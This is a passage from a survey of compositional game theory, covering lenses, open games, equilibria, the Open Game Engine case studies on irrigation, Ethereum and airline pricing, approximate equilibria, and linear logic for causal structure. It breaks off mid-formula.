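1. For each x, apply δ to the outcomes q(x, y) to get the second player's reply f(x).
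2. Apply ε to the outcomes q(x, f(x)) to get the first player's choice a.
3. The play is (a, f(a)).

In the entry game, the incumbent replies to entry by sharing, because 1 is more than −1. The entrant then compares 0 for staying out with 1 for entering, and enters. This is backward induction, the usual method of solving a game from its last move. Bolt, Hedges and Zahn explain in *Sequential games and nondeterministic selection functions* (2018) that the product always gives the play of a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which every player's strategy is best from every position, even those that play never reaches. This remains true for infinitely many moves if the outcome function is continuous, although game theory textbooks often say that backward induction can't handle infinite games. The same product appears in backtracking algorithms and in proof theory, according to *A Game-Theoretic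 Computational Interpretation of Proofs in Classical Analysis* (2012).

The product finds one subgame-perfect play but can't find them all. Suppose the incumbent gets 1 whether it fights or shares. Then there are two subgame-perfect plays, because the entrant enters if the incumbent would share and stays out if it would fight. A version of the product that returns sets of plays must assign a single value to entering. If it uses the entrant's larger payoff, 1, it returns "enter and share" and "enter and fight". The second is wrong, because the entrant enters expecting the incumbent to share. The product also misses "stay out". Bolt and colleagues proved that no better choice of value avoids the problem. The product gives exactly the right set for every second player and every outcome function only if the first player's selection function ignores the outcomes.

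Players who move at the same time need a different product, the Nash product. It consists of the pairs (x, y) such that ε selects x when y is fixed and δ selects y when x is fixed. When ε and δ are the argmax functions for the two players' payoffs, these pairs are the Nash equilibria. *A Category Theoretic Approach to Approximate Game Theory* (2025) writes this as "Nash = argmax ⊗ argmax".

### Lenses

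Players choose moves by considering the payoffs that follow, so connecting two games requires passing moves forward and payoffs back. A lens from (X, S) to (Y, R) does this with two functions, v: X → Y going forward and u: X × R → S going back. Programmers use lenses to edit data. For example, v might read the phone number in a contact's record, and u might take the old record and a new number and return the updated record.

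Here is an example with money. An orchard turns x kilos of apples into x/2 litres of juice, and picking costs it 1 euro per kilo, so if it receives r euros its profit is r − x. A bottler turns y litres into 2y bottles. If they sell for q euros each, the bottler keeps 1 euro per litre and gives the orchard the remaining 2yq − y. Call the orchard's lens λ and the bottler's μ. Their composite is:

v(x) = v_μ(v_λ(x))

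u(x, q) = u_λ(x, u_μ(v_λ(x), q))

With 100 kilos of apples, the orchard sends 50 litres to the bottler, who fills 100 bottles. At 3 euros a bottle, the bottler takes in 300 euros and passes back 250, which leaves the orchard with a profit of 150. The backward functions take the quantities as input because the costs depend on them, but the backward function in a Chu morphism takes only a column, so its output can't depend on the row.

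### What an open game contains

An open game G from (X, S) to (Y, R) has four parts:

- a set Σ of strategy profiles, usually with one strategy for each decision in the game
- a play function P: Σ × X → Y, which gives the move that a profile makes after an observation
- a coplay function C: Σ × X × R → S, which gives the payoff to pass back to earlier games
- for each context (h, k), a set E(h, k) of profiles that are in equilibrium

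The context supplies the history and continuation that the game lacks. The history h ∈ X is what has happened so far, and the continuation k: Y → R gives the payoff each move will bring. For each strategy profile, P and C together form a lens. Ghani and colleagues originally used a best-response relation on strategy profiles, in which the equilibria are the profiles that are best responses to themselves. Later papers, such as *The algebra of predicting agents* (2018), use the set of equilibria directly.

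The basic open game is a decision, in which one player observes an element of X and chooses an element of Y to maximise a number. Its type is (X, 1) → (Y, ℝ), where 1 is a set with one element, so a decision passes nothing back. A strategy is a function σ: X → Y. It is in equilibrium in the context (h, k) if σ(h) is in argmax(k), so only the strategy's response to the actual history h matters.

A lens by itself counts as a game without players. It has one strategy profile, which is always in equilibrium because there are no players who could gain by changing it. A game from (1, 1) to (1, 1) depends on nothing outside it and is an ordinary, complete game.

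### Joining them

Suppose G goes from (X, S) to (Y, R) and H goes from (Y, R) to (Z, Q). In the sequential composite, the lenses compose as above. A pair (σ, τ) is in equilibrium in the context (h, k) if both of these hold:

- σ is in equilibrium in G in the context (h, k′), where k′(y) = C_H(τ, y, k(P_H(τ, y)))
- τ is in equilibrium in H in the context (P_G(σ, h), k)

The first condition makes H, played according to τ, part of G's future, and the second makes G, played according to σ, part of H's past.

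For two games side by side, a pair (σ₁, σ₂) is in equilibrium in the context ((h₁, h₂), k) if σ₁ is in equilibrium in (h₁, k₁) and σ₂ is in equilibrium in (h₂, k₂), where

k₁(y₁) = the first payoff in k(y₁, P₂(σ₂, h₂))

k₂(y₂) = the second payoff in k(P₁(σ₁, h₁), y₂).

Each game's context is thus the outside world plus the other game, with the other game's strategies held fixed. Ghani and colleagues proved that open games form a monoidal category under these two operations, if games that differ only in the names of their strategies count as the same. The order of assembling the parts therefore doesn't matter, and diagrams of boxes and wires describe games unambiguously. Wires in these diagrams can bend only from forward to backward, and such a bend turns an outcome into a payoff for an earlier player.

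### The Prisoner's Dilemma from two decisions

Row and Column each have a decision from (1, 1) to ({C, D}, ℝ), where C means cooperate and D means defect. Side by side, the two decisions form an open game from (1, 1) to ({C, D}², ℝ²). Its history is trivial, and the payoff table from the first section serves as its continuation. We can check each strategy profile by working out the context it creates for each player:

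| Profile | Row's payoffs from C and D | Column's payoffs from C and D | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, C | 3 and 5 | 3 and 5 | no, both would switch |
| C, D | 0 and 1 | 3 and 5 | no, Row would switch |
| D, C | 3 and 5 | 0 and 1 | no, Column would switch |
| D, D | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 | yes |

Ghani and colleagues proved that placing decisions side by side gives exactly the pure-strategy Nash equilibria, for any number of players and any payoffs. As the table shows, finding them this way takes the same comparisons as the usual method.

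The parts are also reusable. Suppose the robbers' gang fines anyone who confesses, reducing their payoff by 3. The fine is a lens that passes the player's move forward unchanged and subtracts 3 from the returning payoff if the move was D. With this lens attached to each decision, a player gets 3 from C and 2 from D if the other cooperates, and 0 from C and −2 from D if the other defects. Cooperating is now better in both cases, so the only equilibrium is for both to cooperate. The new game reuses the decisions and the original payoff table unchanged.

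### An empty threat

In the entry game, the entrant has a decision from (1, 1) to ({out, enter}, ℝ). The incumbent's game starts from ({out, enter}, ℝ). The incumbent sees the entrant's move and replies, and its game then sends both moves forward. When the two payoffs come back, the incumbent keeps its own and its game passes the entrant's payoff back. A full strategy for the incumbent includes a reply to staying out, but this has no effect on the payoffs, so the table lists only the reply to entry:

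| Profile | Entrant's payoffs from staying out and entering | Incumbent's payoffs from fighting and sharing | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| out, fight | 0 and −1 | 2 and 2 | yes |
| out, share | 0 and 1 | 2 and 2 | no |
| enter, fight | 0 and −1 | −1 and 1 | no |
| enter, share | 0 and 1 | −1 and 1 | yes |

In the first equilibrium, the incumbent keeps the entrant out by threatening a price war. The threat is empty, because once the entrant is in, fighting would give the incumbent −1 instead of 1. The composite game still counts this profile as an equilibrium, because the rule for decisions checks only the reply to the actual history, in which the entrant stays out. So the profile is a Nash equilibrium but is not subgame perfect. Backward induction had excluded it, because that method works out the best reply to every move before the entrant chooses.

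Hedges (2017), in *Morphisms of open games*, explains that the rules for joining games in sequence and in parallel build in Nash equilibrium, whereas economists normally describe a game first and choose a solution concept afterwards. Hedges had earlier changed the rule for sequential play to get subgame-perfect equilibria, but the new rule was incompatible with parallel play, so the diagrams no longer worked. Ghani, Kupke and colleagues introduced an operation that makes a later game depend on an earlier move and requires a good reply to every possible move.

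Hedges's own solution, from 2017, keeps the original rule and considers how an equilibrium is built from the game's parts. A strategy profile and a continuation form a "state" if the profile is in equilibrium whatever the history. With these payoffs, the incumbent's plan to fight isn't part of a state, because fighting isn't the best response to entry. Joining states of the two parts therefore gives (enter, share) but not (out, fight), even though (out, fight) is a state of the whole game. Hedges proved that the equilibria built by joining states are exactly the subgame-perfect ones in any finite game where the players move in turn, see all earlier moves and have the same options whatever happened before.

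The paper also gives a way to avoid the unnecessary reply when the entrant stays out. Hedges defines a product of two open games in which the history determines which one the players play. The players need strategies for both, just as a supplier of T & S in linear logic must be able to make both tea and soup. In the entry game, one of the two would be a game without players, used when the entrant stays out.

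### What one must know about the parts

The composition rules use each part's equilibria in whatever context the other parts create, so knowing its equilibria in one context of its own isn't enough. Hedges points out that joining states side by side gives an equilibrium only for payoffs without interaction, where no player's move affects anyone else.

The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma shows why all the contexts are needed. Suppose there is a probability of 0.8 of another round after each one. From the second round on, both players cooperate as long as nobody has ever defected and defect for ever otherwise. If both cooperate in the first round, each expects a total of 3/(1 − 0.8) = 15. After any other first round, the later rounds are worth 0.8/(1 − 0.8) = 4 to each player. The first round therefore has this continuation:

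| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 15, 15 | 4, 9 |
| Row defects | 9, 4 | 5, 5 |

In this context, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, even though the first round consists of the same two decisions, still made using argmax. You can predict the cooperative equilibrium from how those decisions respond in every context, but not from the fact that a single round ends in defection.

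Ghani, Kupke and colleagues similarly build the infinitely repeated game as one round followed by a copy of the whole repeated game, in which strategies may depend on the first round's moves. They don't need to fix in advance how to combine the rounds' payoffs, because the continuation can be any function of the infinite sequence of moves.

Open games are compositional in that the equilibria of the whole game follow from how its parts behave in every context. Therefore, if two open games have the same play, coplay and equilibria in every context, apart from the names of their strategies, one can replace the other in any larger game without affecting its equilibria.

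However, a complete description of a part can be very large. "Argmax" is enough to describe one decision, but twenty players with two options each have 2²⁰ strategy profiles, over a million, and the context determines which of these are equilibria. Hedges calls it a reasonable complaint that the diagrams contain no information about equilibria, so answering questions about equilibria still requires the tedious calculation.

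Some information also disappears when a game is complete. Ghani and colleagues compare the Prisoner's Dilemma with a game in which one person tries to pick the largest of 1, 2, 3 and 4. Each game has four strategy profiles, and one profile is the best response to all four. The two games are equal as arrows in the category, despite having different numbers of players. This equality depends only on best responses, so it holds even though the prisoners' regret at not having cooperated has no counterpart in the other game. A more detailed version of the category distinguishes the two games.

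### A dialogue with everyone else

In 2019 Hedges connected open games with the game semantics of the 1990s by treating an open game as a system that talks to its environment:

1. The environment chooses the initial state x.
2. The system chooses the move y.
3. The environment chooses the payoff r.
4. The system chooses the payoff s to pass back.

The system's choice of y can depend on x, and its choice of s can depend on x and r, so its strategy is a lens. The environment chooses x first, and its choice of r can depend on y, so its strategy is a context (h, k). When two lenses compose, the system plays both dialogues at once, the environment copies the moves between them, and outsiders see only the first and last parts. Abramsky and Jagadeesan used the same copying and hiding to compose strategies.

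The link is de Paiva's original dialectica categories, in which the backward function may depend on the row. If all the table entries are the same, the condition on them always holds, so a morphism is just a lens. Dusko Pavlović pointed this out to Hedges. Blass had already interpreted dialectica categories as dialogues.

In Hedges's dialogue, the system wins if its strategy profile is in equilibrium, and the environment tries to prevent this. Unlike in Abramsky and Jagadeesan's games, the moves alone don't determine the winner. In the entry game, the profiles (out, fight) and (out, share) lead to the same moves and payoffs, but only the first is an equilibrium. They differ only in what the incumbent would have done if the entrant had entered. A strategy profile that wins in every context would be the counterpart of a winning strategy, but Hedges says such profiles are rare in real examples.

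The players within the system have ordinary motives, which partly answers Hodges's question about why anyone would want to win a logical game. But the environment still has no reason to prevent an equilibrium.

### Two players who both wait

A lens enforces an order in time, because the move y can't depend on the payoff r that follows it. In the second half of the 2019 paper, Hedges replaces lenses with a more symmetric construction that allows feedback. This construction can describe a version of matching pennies in which each player can respond to the other's move, although no real game could work this way. The first player gets 1 if the coins match, the second gets 1 if they differ, and the loser gets 0, so each would like to move after the other.

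If each player picks a side without looking at the other's coin, there is no equilibrium, as in the ordinary game. If the first player copies the second, and the second shows heads regardless, the coins match and the second player loses. This is an equilibrium because the second player would also lose with tails. Hedges gives four equilibria of this kind, in which one player commits to a side and the other responds.

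If the first player waits to copy and the second waits to do the opposite, neither ever moves. The cut rule prevented the same kind of deadlock between Anna's and Ben's programs. In Hedges's game, the players can choose the deadlocked strategies, but the result isn't an equilibrium. Hedges assumes that everyone prefers any payoff to a game that never finishes, so either player would rather move first and lose.

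### Verdict

The main new result is that a game's equilibria can be calculated from its open parts, even though joining games changes what each player should do. The replacement guarantee meets the second criterion of the test for insight only weakly, since one may need to know how a part behaves in every possible context. Open games have no short summary of a part comparable to a session type. Bolt and colleagues' theorem meets the third criterion because it rules out a general method for finding all subgame-perfect plays with selection functions. Escardó and Oliva's extension of backward induction to infinite games corrects a textbook mistake about interaction.

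Much of the rest of the theory is bookkeeping. The theorems that recover known Nash equilibria are necessary checks on the definition, but we learn nothing about the games from them. Analysing the entry game as a composite of open games took the same comparisons as an ordinary analysis, and it kept an equilibrium that rests on an empty threat, which backward induction removes. The 2016 theory also lacked randomised strategies, so matching pennies had no equilibrium in it. The connection with dialectica categories explains why contexts and lenses fit together so well, but Hedges didn't use it to apply a theorem about proofs or programs to economics.

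## What open games have been used for, 2017 to 2026

The open games of 2016 left out much of what economists model. Play had to stop after finitely many moves, players couldn't randomise, and every player knew everything about the game. Researchers removed these limits over the next few years, then wrote software and applied it to irrigation systems, blockchains and airline fares.

### Rounds without end

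Backward induction starts from the last round of a game, so it can't be used on an infinitely repeated game. In their 2017 work on repetition, Ghani and colleagues define the equilibria of such a game by two conditions. The first-round choices must be in equilibrium given how everyone will play afterwards, and the rest of the strategy must be an equilibrium of the rest of the game, whatever happens in the first round. The second condition makes the definition circular, so more than one set of strategies can satisfy it, including the empty set. They take the largest such set.

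Leaving open how the rounds' payoffs combine allows equilibria in which a player could do better by changing every round's choice. Suppose someone decides every day whether to press a button, and gets 1 for pressing it every day forever and 0 otherwise. Never pressing counts as an equilibrium because the definition considers changing only one day's choice at a time, and pressing once still gives 0. Checking one round at a time is enough if later payoffs count for less and less, as economists usually assume.

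Payoffs passed back to earlier games caused another difficulty. The payoff a repeated game passes back depends on the payoff its remainder passes back, and so on without end, so the equation can have many solutions. Ghani and colleagues therefore consider only games that pass payoffs back unchanged.

### Chance and hidden information

Chance was hard to add to open games because a composite lens runs its first forward function twice. In the orchard example, it runs the orchard's function once to send juice to the bottler and again to work out the payment. If the yield is random, the second run can give a different answer, and the bottler might pay for 60 litres after receiving 50. Bolt, Hedges and Zahn explain in *Bayesian open games* (2019) that this is why lenses made of random functions don't form a category.

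Their solution uses a more general kind of lens, due to Mitchell Riley, that keeps a private record. The forward function takes x and produces a random pair (a, y), where a is the record and y is the move. The backward function then uses the record a instead of repeating the calculation. Contexts also need a hidden state θ, which may be correlated with what a player observes and may affect the payoff.

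In one example, a coin lands on its favoured side 75% of the time, and heads and tails are equally likely to be the favoured side. The player flips it and sees the result. Someone else secretly flips a second coin, θ, with the same bias towards the same side, and the player earns 1 for correctly guessing how it landed. Both coins show heads with probability 5/16, and the player's coin shows heads while θ shows tails with probability 3/16. After seeing heads, the player should therefore believe that θ shows heads with probability 5/8, and guess heads. A context that listed the observation and the payoffs separately would lose the connection between the two coins.

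A strategy is in equilibrium if it maximises the expected payoff after every observation that has a positive probability. This rule lets Bolt and colleagues represent the Bayesian games that John Harsanyi introduced in 1967, in which chance gives each player private information, such as how much a bidder values a painting. *Compositional Game Theory with Mixed Strategies* (2020) handles only randomised strategies, using a different method. Matching pennies now has its usual equilibrium when represented as an open game. Economists could not have taken open games seriously without these features, but, as Bolt and colleagues acknowledge, classical game theory already handled them.

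### Rebuilding the definition

Each new version of open games required a lot of proof. Even the simplest open game has eight components, and anyone who changed a component had to prove from scratch that the new games could still be joined in sequence and in parallel. Atkey, Kupke and colleagues say in *Compositional Game Theory, Compositionally* (2021) that this discouraged researchers from trying alternatives.

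Atkey and colleagues build the definition of an open game in three stages. The first is a structure that carries moves forward and payoffs back, such as lenses. The second adds a test for equilibrium, and the third adds the strategies. Each stage has a short list of conditions, and meeting them guarantees that the resulting games compose. To get Bayesian games, for example, one replaces the lenses in the first stage. The method also produced new versions of open games. It saves work for mathematicians who design new kinds of game, but it doesn't make any particular game easier to solve.

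### Separating the player from the decision

The original open games treat a player and a decision as the same thing, so they can't easily describe one player who makes several decisions. *Towards Foundations of Categorical Cybernetics* (Capucci, Gavranović and colleagues, 2021) separates the two. It puts the moves and payoffs in an arena, and players attach to the arena from outside, supplying strategies and receiving payoffs.

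The arena for the Prisoner's Dilemma has places for two strategies. If a separate player in each place maximises their own payoff, both defect as usual. The same arena can instead have a single player who controls both moves and maximises the total payoff. With the payoffs in the first section, the total is 6 if both sides cooperate, 5 if only one defects and 2 if both defect, so this player cooperates on both sides.

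The same construction describes machine learning. The strategies are a neural network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and the player is the training method. Data passes forward through the network, and information about errors passes back with a correction for the weights. Gradient descent, one such method, replaces a weight p with p − α∇p, where ∇p is the slope of the error and α is the step size.

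Capucci and colleagues apply this to generative adversarial networks, in which one network generates images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Both receive the same signal, but one moves down the slope and the other up. The second network appears twice in the diagram because it processes both real and generated images. A single player supplies the weights for both copies, much as one person chose both moves in the modified Prisoner's Dilemma.

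Brendan Fong, David Spivak and Rémy Tuyéras had already shown in *Backprop as Functor* (2017) that learners of this kind are a special case of open games. Their definition doesn't require a learner to improve. *Reinforcement Learning in Categorical Cybernetics* (2024) adds statistical inference and software servers to what the framework covers. As with Pratt's universal Chu spaces, this breadth is weak evidence that the framework offers insight. Its practical benefit is that software written for players can be adapted for learners.

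### Software that checks equilibria

The main software is the Open Game Engine, an open-source extension of the programming language Haskell. CyberCat Institute's *Open Game Engine* lists applications including work on token auctions and financial contracts, supported by the Ethereum Foundation. The institute's *From Equilibrium Checking to Learning with the Open Game Engine* (2025) describes the engine as fundamentally an equilibrium checker. It doesn't search for equilibria itself; the user proposes a strategy for each player, and the engine reports each player's payoff and whether another move would increase it.

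Frey, Hedges and colleagues (2021), in *Composing games into complex institutions*, used the engine to compare ways of sharing irrigation water in Nepal. In the simplest version, 10 units of water pass three farmers in turn. Each can open a gate a crack and take 2 units, or flood the field and take up to 5. If everyone opens the gate a crack, each farmer gets 2 units, and the engine finds that any of them could get 5 by flooding instead. If everyone floods, it finds no profitable change. The third farmer gets nothing either way, because no water is left.

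Frey and colleagues then add a monitor, who receives a fifth of the water the farmers take and can spend one unit of effort on catching those who flood. A farmer who is caught loses another 70% of the water taken, which leaves 10%. If the monitor works, flooding is worth 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 to a farmer and opening the gate a crack is worth 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. If all three farmers open their gates only a crack, the monitor earns 0.2 × 6 − 1 = 0.2, compared with 0 for shirking. So honest monitoring with fair sharing is an equilibrium. No single mechanism that Frey and colleagues tried made fair sharing stable, so they had to combine several.

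An ordinary solver would have found these equilibria, because the game has four players with two options each and so only 16 outcomes. The paper's other two cases are a market for carbon permits and a choice between paying a farm worker a fixed wage or by output. Frey and colleagues model both but report no equilibria for them.

CyberCat Institute's *a software engine for game theoretic modelling part 2* (2022) models a simplified version of the Ethereum blockchain, in which a proposer adds a block to a chain and two validators vote on which block comes last. A validator is rewarded in the next round if the block it voted for is on the winning branch. The engine confirms that honest behaviour is an equilibrium. The modellers then suppose an earlier proposer has deliberately delayed a block, so the validators see two candidates. Both validators voting for the honest block is an equilibrium,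 but so is both voting for the attacker's.

This is a coordination problem, like two friends choosing a café. An earlier paper had already described the attack, and the modellers put the delayed block in by hand, so the engine didn't discover it. They also left out time, so the model can't show whether a proposer would want to wait.

The engine also reports that choosing at random is not an equilibrium for the validators. The stated explanation is that they may vote for different blocks and lose their rewards. But if the blocks are otherwise alike, a validator facing another who picks at random does equally well voting for either block, so choosing at random is an equilibrium. Something else in the model, perhaps its treatment of tied votes, must be responsible for the engine's result.

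*Using Open Games to Model Real-Life Financial Services* (Bacha, Genovese and Zahn, 2023) studies a contract for reserving space on Ethereum at today's price. The contract's inventors had already shown that it makes sense only if both buyer and seller dislike risk. The new model calculated the fees both sides would accept at different levels of risk aversion. This is useful consultancy, though other numerical tools could do it too. Most of these case studies come from people with a stake in the method. Hedges reports co-founding 20squares, the company that did this work, in *A compositional approach to game-theoretic economic modelling*, a record kept by the British research funder UKRI.

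The latest project turns the engine from an equilibrium checker into a learning system, in which each decision passes its payoff to an optimiser that repeatedly adjusts the strategy. By June 2025, Hedges and two colleagues had spent six months on a pilot with a major airline. The program can learn the best prices against a fixed competitor, with strong guarantees that learning will converge. It can also train both competitors at once, but with few such guarantees. The team expects an advantage over ordinary models because connecting flights link the markets for different routes, but the CyberCat Institute gives no comparison.

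### An advance in representation

Frey and colleagues call their approach a "representational advance" and write that "classical game theory has no formal limitation that compositional game theory overcomes". They compare it to modern programming languages, which can compute only what machine code can, but let people write programs they would never manage in machine code.

In the irrigation example, the game without a monitor has a payoff table with 8 outcomes and 24 payoffs. Adding a monitor increases the table to 16 outcomes, and changing the cost of monitoring then changes the payoffs for 8 of them. If the farmers take random turns as monitor, the game needs three tables of different shapes and a chance move to choose between them. In the engine, all three versions reuse the same component for a farmer's plot.

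The argument is reasonable, but the comparison is with tables written by hand. An economist who generates the table with an ordinary program also has to change only one number. Frey and colleagues say their method let them explore the irrigation schemes quickly, but nobody seems to have measured how much time it saves, which the fourth criterion of the test for insight would require.

Zhu (2026) writes in *Game Petri Nets* that open games compose exactly but have no built-in way to represent resources, make one process wait for another, or work out which states a system can reach. Zhu attaches small games to the places of a Petri net, and the outcome of each game produces tokens that determine which games can follow.

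If only one game is active at a time, a later part of the system matters to earlier players only through the payoffs they expect on entering it. Those few numbers replace the list of responses to every context that an open game may need. The computation needed to find equilibrium values then depends on the sum of the games' sizes instead of the product. Zhu cites a cybersecurity study of a network with 39 segments, in which splitting up the model reduced it from roughly 10²⁵ nodes to 10⁴. A few numbers are enough because they assume a particular way of playing the later games. If those games have several equilibria, as in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, someone has to choose one before these payoffs can be calculated.

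### Nearly best choices

Payoffs in real problems are usually estimates. In *A Category Theoretic Approach to Compositional Approximation in Game Theory*, Ghani (2025) asks how small errors in the payoffs affect a game's equilibria, and whether one can work out the effect from the game's parts.

Call two payoff functions k and k′ ε-close if they differ by at most ε at every option. For a selection function G, which takes a payoff function and returns the acceptable choices, Ghani defines the ε-approximation by

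(T_ε G)(k) = {x : x ∈ G(k′) for some k′ that is ε-close to k}.

So a choice is approximately acceptable for the real payoffs if it is exactly acceptable for some payoffs close to them. The usual definition instead accepts any option that comes within ε of the best:

ε-argmax(k) = {x : k(x) ≥ k(x′) − ε for every x′}.

Ghani shows how the two are related:

ε-argmax ⊆ T_ε(argmax) ⊆ 2ε-argmax

For the first part, if an option is within ε of the best, raising its payoff by ε makes it the best or ties it for best. This requires being able to tell whether two options are the same, which is always possible if there are finitely many. For the second, if x is best for k′, changing back to k can lower the payoff of x by at most ε and raise a rival's by at most ε, so x is at most 2ε behind. In fact T_ε(argmax) and 2ε-argmax are equal, since raising x by ε and lowering all its rivals by ε makes up a gap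 of 2ε. If three options pay 10, 8 and 7 and ε is 1, the second becomes acceptable because it and the first could both be worth 9.

For games played in parallel, Ghani proves that

T_ε(G ⊗ H) = T_ε G ⊗ T_ε H.

On the left, a single adjusted payoff table has to make everybody's choice acceptable. On the right, each side can adjust its own payoffs separately. The Prisoner's Dilemma shows why the separate adjustments fit together. From mutual cooperation, each player would gain 2 by defecting. With ε = 1, we can raise a player's payoff for staying from 3 to 4 and lower the payoff for switching from 5 to 4. Making these changes for both players gives one table:

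| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 4, 4 | 0, 4 |
| Row defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium of this table. The adjustments never conflict, because Row's change only Row's payoffs and Column's change only Column's.

For two players who maximise payoffs, this is close to the textbook definition of an approximate equilibrium, in which nobody can gain more than a fixed amount by switching. The theorem also covers other kinds of player, and G and H can be games with many players. Ghani defines the distance between two games as the smallest ε for which each one's choices are always among the ε-approximate choices of the other. If we replace each of two parallel games with one at distance at most ε, the whole also changes by at most ε, so errors don't add up as the game grows. Earlier theorems about open games allowed a part to be replaced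 only by one that behaved identically in every context. Measuring the distance may still mean considering every possible payoff function.

For games in sequence, Ghani proves only one direction:

T_ε(H ∘ G) ⊆ T_ε H ∘ T_ε G

If differences in payoffs don't grow as the games pass them back, every approximate equilibrium of the whole is made of approximate equilibria of the parts. Ghani thinks the converse is unlikely to be provable, and an example shows that it is false. Let G be the two prisoners' decisions and H their payoff table, treated as a game without players. Approximating G with ε = 1 allows mutual cooperation, as we have just seen. But the complete game H ∘ G receives no payoffs from outside, so there is nothing to adjust. Its approximation is therefore the game itself for every ε, and mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium of that game.

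The example also contradicts Ghani's claim, stated without proof, that replacing games in a sequence can increase the distance only by a bounded amount. Replacing G by its approximation changes it by at most 1, but the two complete games then have different equilibria, and no ε is large enough to make up the difference. A bound would require a different definition of distance or a restriction on where the payoffs enter.

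### A category of transformers

In *Categorical Foundations of AI Agents*, Wang (2026) gives categories for agents, for their plans and for transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. Wang separates an "intelligence phase", in which a person and a language model produce a plan for the agents, from an "execution phase", in which the agents carry it out.

An object in the category of transformers is a set of labelled steps, with an order specifying which steps come before others. The labels can be names of operations such as "add" or "word embedding", but the definition allows any labels, so the steps of a cooking recipe also count as a transformer. An object doesn't have to record a network's weights, so a trained network and an untrained one can be the same object.

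The main restriction is that the order may not contain an N shape, which is four steps where the first comes before the second, the third comes before the fourth, and the first also comes before the fourth, with no other relations between them. Wang uses a theorem from earlier work that the finite orders without an N shape are exactly those that can be built by putting steps in sequence or side by side.

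But ordinary language models contain the forbidden shape if one looks at each word separately. In many of them, a word's second layer uses the first-layer results for that word and earlier words. The first word's first layer therefore comes before both words' second layers, while the second word's first layer comes before only its own second layer. Wang avoids this by treating an operation on the whole text as one step, so the definition depends on how finely one describes the network. It has no consequences for what a transformer can learn or how an agent will behave. Ghani's definition is equally abstract, but it led to a theorem about how much the equilibria of a larger game can change.

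### Verdict

Ghani's result for parallel games meets the second criterion for insight, and the failure for games in sequence meets the third. Both findings matter more to the question of parts and wholes than the case studies do, though nobody has yet used them on a real problem. The 2017 and 2019 extensions mostly let open games express what economists could already express.

The software may well be a good way to build models. To show that it meets the fourth criterion, its developers could give the same changing specification to two teams, one with the engine and one with ordinary tools, and compare the time taken and the mistakes made. Comparing the airline project's prices with those of a conventional pricing model could provide a similar test.

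## Linear logic and causal order, 2017 to 2025

An open game's diagram shows who moves before whom. Physicists often start instead from an experiment's inputs and outputs, and want to work out which parts could have influenced which others. Since 2017, some have used linear logic for this, with ⊗ and ⅋ marking a distinction that physicists had already drawn for other reasons.

### Two laboratories

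Anna and Ben work in separate laboratories. Each laboratory receives a system, acts on it and sends it on. If each system is a single bit, Anna's laboratory receives a and sends out a′, and Ben's receives b and sends out b′. The equipment in the two laboratories may be linked, so we describe them together by a joint process, which gives the probability of each pair (a′, b′) for each pair (a, b). Anna can signal to Ben if changing a changes the probabilities for b′. A joint process is non-signalling if neither can signal to the other.

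Kissinger and Uijlen (2017), in *A categorical semantics for causal structure*, build a category of such processes from "raw materials", which for classical probability are tables of non-negative numbers that don't have to add up to any fixed total. In the raw category, one can connect any output to any input, including a device's own input, and some of the results are nonsense. *A complete logic for causal consistency* (Simmons and Kissinger, 2024) gives two examples. If a NOT gate's output is connected to its own input, no value of the bit is consistent, and the total probability is 0. If a plain wire is connected to itself, both values are consistent, and the total is 2.

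To exclude these cases, a type in the new category specifies which states of a raw object are permitted. The dual of this set consists of the tests that give exactly 1 on every permitted state. The permitted set must equal the dual of its dual and contain a multiple of the completely random state, and its dual must contain a multiple of the test that ignores the system. Arrows are the raw processes that send permitted states to permitted states.

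The permitted states of a bit are the distributions (p, 1 − p). A test (x, y) must satisfy xp + y(1 − p) = 1 for every p, so x = y = 1, and the only test is to ignore the bit. A laboratory has the type A ⊸ A′, and the basic test for it is to feed in a bit and ignore the output.

Kissinger and Uijlen proved that the result is a ∗-autonomous category. Let L be the type of Anna's laboratory and M the type of Ben's. L ⊗ M is the double dual of the set of pairs of separate processes, one for each laboratory. L ⅋ M contains everything that gives 1 when one tests the two sides separately. They also proved that L ⊗ M contains exactly the non-signalling processes, and L ⅋ M contains all joint processes. For two bits without laboratories, ⊗ and ⅋ are the same, so they differ only when there are inputs as well as outputs.

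The difference matters when somebody connects the laboratories. Suppose a′ is always the opposite of b. If a cable carries a′ to Ben's input, so that b = a′, the NOT gate's output is its own input again. In a non-signalling process a′ doesn't depend on b, so the cable is safe. A cable from Ben to Anna would also be safe, but using both cables at once would not. Session types rely on the same separation to prevent deadlock.

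### One bit each

If the joint process involves no chance, a′ and b′ are each one of the 16 functions of two bits. Four of these depend only on a, and four only on b. Writing L < M for the processes in which Ben can't signal to Anna, we can count how many fall under each type:

| Type | Restriction | Number of processes |
|---|---|---|
| L ⊗ M | a′ depends only on a, and b′ only on b | 4 × 4 = 16 |
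| L < M | a′ depends only on a | 4 × 16 = 64 |
| M < L | b′ depends only on b | 16 × 4 = 64 |
| L ⅋ M | none | 16 × 16 = 256 |

The second and third rows have only the 16 processes of the first row in common. That leaves 256 − 64 − 64 + 16 = 144 processes that signal in both directions and belong only to L ⅋ M.

Chance adds some less obvious cases:

| Joint process | Anna can signal to Ben | Ben can signal to Anna | Smallest type |
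|---|---|---|---|
| Both outputs show the same coin toss | no | no | L ⊗ M |
| Each output is random, and they differ only if both inputs are 1 | no | no | L ⊗ M |
| b′ copies a, and a′ is random | yes | no | L < M |
| A coin decides whether b′ copies a or a′ copies b, and the other output is 0 | yes | yes | L ⅋ M |
| The bits change places, so a′ = b and b′ = a | yes | yes | L ⅋ M |

The second process is known as a PR box. Anna and Ben can't imitate it by agreeing on answers in advance. Matching for the input pairs 00, 01 and 10 would make all four of their agreed answers equal, so they would also match for 11. A shared coin doesn't help, because it only chooses between such lists of answers. So ⊗ means that neither laboratory can send the other a message. It doesn't imply that they work independently, or even that their only connection is a common past.

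Simmons and Kissinger (2022), in *Higher-order causal theories are models of BV-logic*, explain why no type picks out just the processes with a common past. Taking the double dual adds every combination of permitted processes whose coefficients sum to 1, including combinations with negative coefficients, as long as no probability in the result is negative. The last process in the table shows how far this reaches. It equals

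X + Y + Z − 2U,

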